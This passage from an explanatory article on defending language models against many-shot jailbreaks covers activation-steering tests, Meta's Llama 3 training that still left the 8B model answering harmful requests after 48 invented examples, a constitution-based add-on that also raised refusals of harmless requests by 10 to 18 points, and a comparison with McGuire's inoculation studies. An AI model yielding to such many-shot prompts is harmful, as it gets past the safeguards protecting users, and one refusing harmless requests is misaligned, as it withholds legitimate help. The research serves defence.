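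Ackerman and Panickssery also tried more directly to make the model treat the dialogues as someone else's words, by altering its activations as it read the prompt. They used directions associated with the user's role or with the model's recognition of its own text. If the attack works because the model mistakes the invented answers for its own, this should have weakened it. Every version either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal processing too. This counts slightly against the consistency account, though the model may just have treated the unfamiliar changes as noise.

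### Defences in use

Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on safe answers that followed unsafe examples, and that this neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples. But when Ackerman and Panickssery tested the 8-billion-parameter version without their own defences, it gave inappropriate answers to almost half of one set of harmful requests after 48 examples. Meta's training evidently did not protect this model from every form of the attack.

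Besides using classifiers, developers train models on written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In a research prototype that builds on this approach, Lowet and Kurzeja had a language model write thousands of stories and conversations in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, then used them to train a small add-on for other models. None of this text contained a jailbreak. With the add-on, Qwen 3.5 4B resisted attacks spread over several turns about 30 percentage points more often, and the protection didn't fade in long prompts, as protection from the written instructions had. However, the model also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often. None of the eight attacks in their main tests was a many-shot prompt, so it is not yet clear whether the add-on would change the starting point of the curve or its slope.

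### Is there a human equivalent of training?

The closest human parallel is probably inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire studied in the early 1960s. He used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some participants read weak arguments against such a belief, with replies, and others read only arguments in its favour. When both groups later read stronger arguments against the belief, the first group held on to it better, even when those arguments were new to them.

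Ackerman and Panickssery's training resembles this because it shows the model attacks together with the right response. But McGuire's participants could understand why an argument was weak, whereas the model was not told what was wrong with the invented dialogues. Its training adjusted the weights to make good answers more likely. Nobody knows whether the model learned a general reason to disregard the examples or only learned to recognise such prompts.

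People can also differ in both of the ways that the power law separates. A diner who strongly dislikes a restaurant needs many good reviews to change her mind, but each one still counts. If she learns that the reviews are fake, she has no reason to find a hundred more convincing than ten. McGuire's experiments didn't vary the number of attacks, so they can't show which kind of resistance inoculation produces. Researchers could find out by giving inoculated and uninoculated participants different numbers of misleading reports, and checking whether inoculation only delays when people change their minds or also makes each further report less persuasive.
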